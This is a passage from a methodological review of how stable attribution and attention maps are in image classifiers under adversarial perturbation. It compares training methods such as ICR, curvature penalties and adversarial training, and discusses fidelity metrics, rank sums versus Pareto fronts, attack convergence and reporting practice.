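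Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the lowest entropy a layer can reach limits how much its attention map can change. With two patches, a minimum entropy of 0.69 allows only the map (0.5, 0.5), so the map cannot change. A minimum of 0.5 allows maps from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 apart. A minimum of 0 allows a change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Large learning rates tend to increase the weights that produce the matching scores, which lowers the minimum entropy. ICR can therefore stabilise gradient maps while allowing attention maps to change more.

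The argument gives the largest possible movement, not the movement that a small perturbation actually causes. It explains why attention maps need not improve, but does not prove that they must get worse. To test the role of softmax, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with kernelised attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1. These are the values of R for ViT-B/16 on Imagenette:

| Attention map | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, ICR | Kernelised, baseline | Kernelised, ICR |
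|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, which multiplies the layers' maps | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow, which traces attention through the layers | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, ICR made three of the five maps clearly less stable, even though it stabilised the same network's gradient maps. With kernelised attention, it improved three maps, but mostly from a worse starting point. The last-layer map was still more than twice as sensitive as with softmax, and the map that combines attention with gradients became much less stable. The improvement appeared only with GELU activation. Applying this change to a pretrained transformer requires retraining it.

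The failure on attention maps did not fully carry over to CIFAR-10 either. With softmax, ICR reduced the last-layer map's R from 0.91 to 0.00, while rollout's R rose from 0.70 to 0.77. Average entropy was within 0.0001 of its maximum for both networks, so it doesn't explain rollout's improvement. However, the theory concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach, which an average doesn't show.

### Imagenette is not ImageNet

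Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart, while ImageNet includes many breeds of dog and other similar categories. If separating similar classes requires more curvature, stable maps could cost more accuracy on ImageNet. The datasets with ImageNet photographs have been used for quite different tests:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | About 9,500 | Seven training methods under very small attacks |
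| ImageNet-100 | 100 | About 130,000 | Stability of region-based explanations when the image is flipped |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | Attacks on ordinary networks, and adversarial training under random noise |

Jiao and colleagues' main findings on ImageNet-100 and full ImageNet concern different measures. On ImageNet-100, they report that explanations became more stable. On full ImageNet, they report that accuracy on geometrically transformed images rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.30 points. Better accuracy on transformed images does not show that explanations became as stable as they did on ImageNet-100. In their comparison on full ImageNet, Nourelahi and colleagues did not measure stability under attack.

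Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test ICR on full ImageNet, although this would take fairly little compute. Such a test should compare ICR with a well-tuned ordinary network.

### Changing one factor at a time

The reversal of the curvature penalty's effect is a good place to start, because results are missing for ResNet-18 on Imagenette and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 would let both networks run unchanged on both datasets. If the penalty raises R for ResNet-18 on both datasets, the network is the likely cause. If it raises R for both networks on CIFAR-10, the cause is probably the data. If it fails only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination of network and dataset matters.

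Further comparisons can then separate the properties of the data:

| Factor | Comparison | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Image detail | Original Imagenette images, and copies shrunk to 32 × 32 and enlarged again | Pixel count, classes and training images |
| Training-set size | All of CIFAR-10, and a random 9,500 images | Image size and classes |
| Number of classes | 10,000 ImageNet images from 10 classes, and 10,000 from 100 classes | Image size and total images |
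| Attack size | Perturbations of length 1, 3 and 7 at 224 × 224 | The trained network |

Changing the number of classes while keeping the total number of images fixed also changes the number of images per class, so the comparison needs a second version with 1,000 images in every class. If both versions give the same result, the number of classes is the more likely cause.

In every comparison, each method's settings need to be tuned separately, with the same number of trials per method. Otherwise, a penalty weight chosen for Imagenette could make a method look bad on CIFAR-10. The attack also needs enough steps to reach its maximum permitted length. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, that length should be 7 to match a length of 1 on the originals.

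Ivankay and colleagues found in their MNIST experiments that starting weights matter too, so each comparison needs repeated runs. Training each of the four combinations of network and dataset five times with each method (ordinary training, the curvature penalty and ICR) would take 60 runs, plus the search for settings. The comparison should use each method's change in R from ordinary training on the same dataset and network. If this change varies as much between repeated runs as between datasets, the experiment has not shown that the dataset matters.

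## What should be reported beside a robustness score?

Replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50 lowered its attribution sensitivity (R) on Imagenette from 0.61 to 0.00, the lowest value Mehrpanah and colleagues measured for this network and dataset. It also cut clean accuracy from 77% to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes.

More robustness scores would not have revealed the problem, because the robustness score R was 0.00 for all six gradient-based attribution methods tested, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The paper warns that a single robustness measure can mislead, as can several correlated ones, so it reports accuracy, training cost and the number of settings to tune beside R.

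The collapse probably happened because the weights had adapted to ReLU. For an input of 0, ReLU returns 0 but softplus with β = 1 returns 0.69, so the later layers received inputs unlike any in training. In the transformer, the replacement was GELU, which, like ReLU, returns 0 at 0, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 59%.

### A map that never changes

An accurate network can also have a perfect stability score and useless explanations. Hahnemann and colleagues describe a network that returns the same map for every image. No attack can change this map, but it doesn't help anyone understand a particular prediction. They point out that Robust Attribution Regularization allows this outcome, because its penalty compares the map of an image with the map of its perturbed copy and is zero whenever the two are identical, whatever they show.

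An attribution map that is the same for every image can still be correct. A linear classifier's gradient map, for example, never changes and correctly gives the weight of each pixel. But a doctor can't use such a map to find out which part of a particular tissue image led to the result.

Attention maps can come close to this case. Suppose a transformer gives two patches matching scores of 2 and 0, and an attack swaps them. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the swap gives an R of 1.21. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 10 before the softmax changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, and the same swap gives an R of 0.20. The map is more stable only because it hardly distinguishes the patches. Mehrpanah and colleagues reject temperature scaling partly because it makes attention maps diffuse and uninformative.

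A simple check is to compare one network's maps for different images. If an attack turns a map by 6 degrees and the maps of two unrelated images are typically 70 degrees apart, the maps are both stable and specific to the image. If unrelated images have maps only 7 degrees apart, the small change under attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the maps hardly vary between images anyway.

### Comparing the maps with those of the original network

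Hahnemann and colleagues address the problem by comparing a retrained network with the ordinary network it started from. If x is a clean image, x′ its attacked copy and d the mean squared difference between two maps, their three measures are

vulnerability = average of d(new map of x, new map of x′)

fidelity = average of d(original map of x, new map of x)

deviation = average of d(original map of x, new map of x′)

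All three are distances, so lower is better, even for fidelity. Suppose the original network's maps for two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the retrained network returns (0.5, 0.5) for both. The retrained network's vulnerability is 0 because its map is constant, but its fidelity is (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25, which shows that its maps differ from the originals.

The table gives their results for attacks that preserve the class and try to make the Grad-CAM map highlight a square:

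| Training | Clean accuracy | Vulnerability | Fidelity | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0.163 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 0.059 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.046 |

Fidelity and vulnerability are more informative together than separately. The ordinary network has perfect fidelity because the measure compares it with itself, so an unchanged network gets the best fidelity score. Similarly, a network can score well on vulnerability by producing the same map for every image. PGD-AT and CRC have almost the same clean accuracy, but CRC changed the maps of clean images much more. The correlation between new and original maps was 0.73 for PGD-AT and 0.34 for CRC.

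Hahnemann and colleagues chose the original network's map as the reference because human annotations of the correct explanation are rarely available, and researchers disagree about whether correct explanations exist at all. Training towards human annotations could also force a network to use human concepts. The original network's maps are easy to obtain and come from an accurate classifier.

However, a network's explanations may change for a good reason. In the invented dataset from the earlier accuracy example, one classifier averages a hundred weak pixels and another uses a single strong pixel. Their gradient maps are both exactly right, but they are at right angles to each other. If robust training moves a network from the weak pixels to the strong one, its map should change completely, and a poor fidelity score would be a sign that the map still describes the network correctly.

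Fidelity also depends on whether the two networks predict the same class. PGD-AT lowered accuracy by almost 16 points, so it disagrees with the original network on at least that share of images, and the two networks' maps for those images may explain different classes. This could be why PGD-AT's attacked maps are slightly closer to the original network's maps than its clean maps are, which is an odd result. The attack pushes images towards the correct class, which raised PGD-AT's accuracy from 76.1% to 95.9% and made its predictions match the original network's more often. Computing fidelity only on images that both networks classify the same way would remove this effect.

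Fidelity is therefore best read as a measure of how much the explanations changed, not how good they are. The distance between the maps of two ordinary networks trained from different starting weights would be a useful baseline. Hahnemann and colleagues trained three such networks, so they could compute it without further training.

### Does the map describe the network?

Faithfulness is the extent to which a map highlights what the network uses, and it can be measured without an original network. A common test removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how much the predicted class's probability falls. For example, if removing the top tenth of the pixels lowers that probability from 90% to 40%, while removing a random tenth lowers it only to 80%, the map has highlighted pixels that matter to the prediction.

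Bhusal and colleagues use a test of this kind called ROAD, which fills the removed pixels with values estimated from their surroundings. They report that their smoothing block made maps more stable without making them less faithful.

Raw scores from a removal test are hard to compare between networks, because a robust network's output may change less whichever pixels are removed. A report should therefore give each network's own random-removal result as a baseline. A stricter baseline is the network's average attribution map over many images. Objects are often near the centre of a photograph, so even a constant map that highlights the centre can beat random removal.

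### Ranks, fronts and floors

When a study reports several figures for each method, readers have to combine them. Mehrpanah and colleagues rank their seven training methods on each measure, give methods the same rank if they don't differ significantly, and order the methods by the sum of their ranks. The next table gives each pair of ranks with ResNet-50 first and ViT-B/16 second.

| Training | Accuracy | R | Computation | Settings to tune | Sum |
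|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate (ICR) | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 1 + 1 | 2 + 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Adversarial training | 4 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Smooth activation before training | 6 + 6 | 2 + 2 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Smooth activation after training | 7 + 7 | 1 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Baseline | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

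Changing the activation after training scores 19 and the baseline scores 20, so a method that reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 75% to 10%, no better than guessing, scores better than ordinary training. Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. The drop to 10% lowered the method's accuracy ranking by one place, and a drop to 65% would have done the same.

When the ranks are summed separately for each network, the late activation change beats the baseline only on ResNet-50, where it ruined classification accuracy. Its sum there is 7 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 11, against 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 for the baseline (lower is better). On the transformer, which still classified 59% of images correctly with the late change, the change again scores 11, but the baseline scores 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10.

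The order also depends on which other methods are in the table. If the table had only the baseline and the late change, the baseline would score 1 + 1 for accuracy, 2 + 2 for R and 1 + 1 for the rest, a total of 8. The late change would score 2 + 2, 1 + 1 and 1 + 2, a total of 9. Adding the five other methods reverses the order, although the two networks are unchanged.

A Pareto front avoids both problems because it compares methods directly. It keeps every method that no other method matches or beats on all measures while beating it on at least one. For ResNet-50, comparing each method with ICR, which has 83% accuracy, an R of 0.10 and ordinary training time, is enough to find the front:

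| Training | Accuracy | R | Training time | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77%, worse | 0.61, worse | Equal | No |
| Smooth activation before training | 75%, worse | 0.10, equal | Equal | No |
| Smooth activation after training | 10%, worse | 0.00, better | Equal | Yes |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84%, better | 0.11, worse | About 4 times, worse | Yes |
| Adversarial training | 78%, worse | 0.21, worse | About 4 times, worse | No |
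| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79%, worse | 0.30, worse | About 4 times, worse | No |

ICR is also on the front, and the transformer's results put the same three methods there. The front excludes the baseline but includes the chance-level network, because no other network has an R as low as 0.00. Small differences can also determine which methods are on the front. The explicit penalty stays on the ResNet-50 front only because its accuracy is one point higher than ICR's, and the reported spreads are 2 and 3 points. If the accuracies were equal, the explicit penalty would drop off the front, because ICR has a better R and a shorter training time.

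An accuracy floor removes the useless network. If a user accepts a loss of at most 5 points from the baseline, the floor is 77 − 5 = 72% for ResNet-50 and 67 − 5 = 62% for the transformer. Only the late activation change falls below these floors, with 10% accuracy on ResNet-50 and 59% on the transformer. The front then contains only ICR and the explicit penalty, and the user has to decide whether about one point of accuracy is worth four times the training time.

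The accuracy floor depends on the baseline used to set it. If ordinary training uses the better-tuned learning rate of 0.5, the ResNet-50 floor rises to 78%, 5 points below that baseline's 83%. This also excludes the original baseline and the smooth activation chosen before training. The ordinary Imagenette network of Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3%, and a floor 5 points below that would exclude all seven methods. Researchers should therefore base the floor on what the application needs and set it before they see the stability scores.

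Hahnemann and colleagues combine two of these approaches to choose training settings. They keep the trials on the Pareto front, train them further and pick the best by a weighted sum. For the attacks in the table of fidelity results, clean accuracy has a weight of 1/8 and the distance between the attacked map and the target square has a weight of 2/8. If the values are not scaled before they are added, losing 2 points of accuracy lowers the sum by 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.0025, and moving the map 0.01 further from the square raises it by 0.01 × 2/8 = 0.0025. A weighted sum at least makes this trade-off explicit, so readers who value accuracy more can recalculate the result.

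### An attack that stops too early

A measured R is a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack could produce a larger change. A measured top-k intersection is an upper bound for the same reason.

The explanation attack of Hahnemann and colleagues needed at least 200 steps to converge, long after robust accuracy had levelled off. Someone who checked convergence using only the predictions would have stopped too soon and overestimated the stability of the maps. The figure of 200 comes from one attack on a small network and isn't a universal minimum. A better rule is to double the number of steps until the score stops changing, and to publish the score at each step count. If R is 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.22 after 20, 0.30 after 40 and 0.30 after 80, the attack has probably converged, and the score after 10 steps was a third of the final value.

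Another useful check is to compare the attack with random perturbations, which already cast doubt on the R reported for ICR. The result for the ResNet-50 with the late activation change is even more suspicious, because R was 0.00 under attack but 0.13 under random perturbations. Unless the random perturbations were larger, the perfect stability score was wrong. The attack follows the gradient of R, which depends on the network's second derivatives. If these are almost zero in the collapsed network, the attack has no useful direction to follow.

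The attack settings also limit comparisons within a single study. Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked gradient-based maps with settings that could probably cover only a tenth of the permitted distance. For attention maps they used 50 steps of size 0.05, which would be enough to reach the edge of the permitted region. The R values of 0.11 for a transformer's gradient map and 0.14 for its last attention map therefore don't show which map is more stable.

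### Which images does the score cover?

Many studies measure stability only on correctly classified images, since an explanation of a wrong prediction is harder to judge. This can give a less accurate network a higher score. Suppose a test set has 60 easy images and 40 hard ones, and two networks both have a top-k intersection of 80% on every easy image and 40% on every hard one. Both classify all the easy images correctly, but network A also classifies 36 of the hard ones correctly, while network B classifies only 10. Averaged over correctly classified images, the top-k intersection is 65% for A and about 74% for B.

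A: (60 × 80% + 36 × 40%) / 96 = 65%

B: (60 × 80% + 10 × 40%) / 70 = 74%

Network B appears 9 points more stable because its mistakes removed most of the hard images from its own test.

Bhusal and colleagues avoid this by scoring 1,000 images that all three of their networks classify correctly. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to part of the data. On Imagenette, the images that all three classify correctly make up between 33.7% (96.3 + 70.8 + 66.6 − 200) and 66.6% (the weakest network's accuracy) of the test set. These are probably the easier images, so the scores may not describe the maps a user would see on difficult ones. Adding a weak network would shrink the sample further and change the other networks' scores.

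It is best to report the robustness score twice, once for the shared images and once for all test images, with each attribution map explaining the predicted class. The difference between the two scores shows how much restricting the test to shared images changes the result. Reports should also give the number of shared images.

Averages can also hide a small number of very unstable maps. For ICR on ResNet-50, R had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.24 across images. If 95% of images had an R of 0.05 and the other 5% had an R of 1.05, the mean would also be 0.10 and the standard deviation would be 0.22, but the maps for that 5% would turn by 63 degrees. The actual distribution may differ, but the share of images with R above some threshold would show users how common very unstable maps are.

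### A worked report

The table below applies these points to ICR with ResNet-50. "Not given" marks items that Mehrpanah and colleagues don't state in their main comparison or their description of the experimental setup.

| What to report | ICR |
|---|---|
| Dataset and network | Imagenette at 224 × 224 pixels, ResNet-50 trained from random weights |
| Clean accuracy | 83% ± 2 |
| Baseline accuracy | 77% ± 3, at a learning rate a hundred times lower |
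| Attribution sensitivity | 0.10 ± 0.24 for vanilla-gradient maps, baseline 0.61 ± 0.54 |
| Attack | 10 steps of size 0.01, radius 1 on standardised pixels |
| Attack convergence | Number of steps needed not given |
| Random perturbations | R of 0.15, baseline 0.23 |
| Images scored | 500, rule for misclassified images not given |
| Faithfulness | Not given |
| Training time for one run | About the same as ordinary training |
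| Search for settings | Grid search over learning rates, number of runs and total time not given |
| Number of starting weights (seeds) | Not given |

The missing seeds matter because the ± for R describes only differences between images, so readers can't tell how much R varies between training runs. The missing search time matters because a user has to find a learning rate close to the point where training fails, and every failed run adds to the total. The time for one run, like the time per epoch, can therefore be a poor guide to the time needed to obtain the final network.

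Some of the gaps would take little computation to fill. A removal test on 500 images, with ten removal levels and a random baseline, takes 500 × 10 × 2 = 10,000 forward passes, about as many as one epoch of training on Imagenette's 9,500 training images, and needs no backward passes. Repeating the training with five seeds takes more computation, but for ICR and its baseline this is only ten ordinary training runs.
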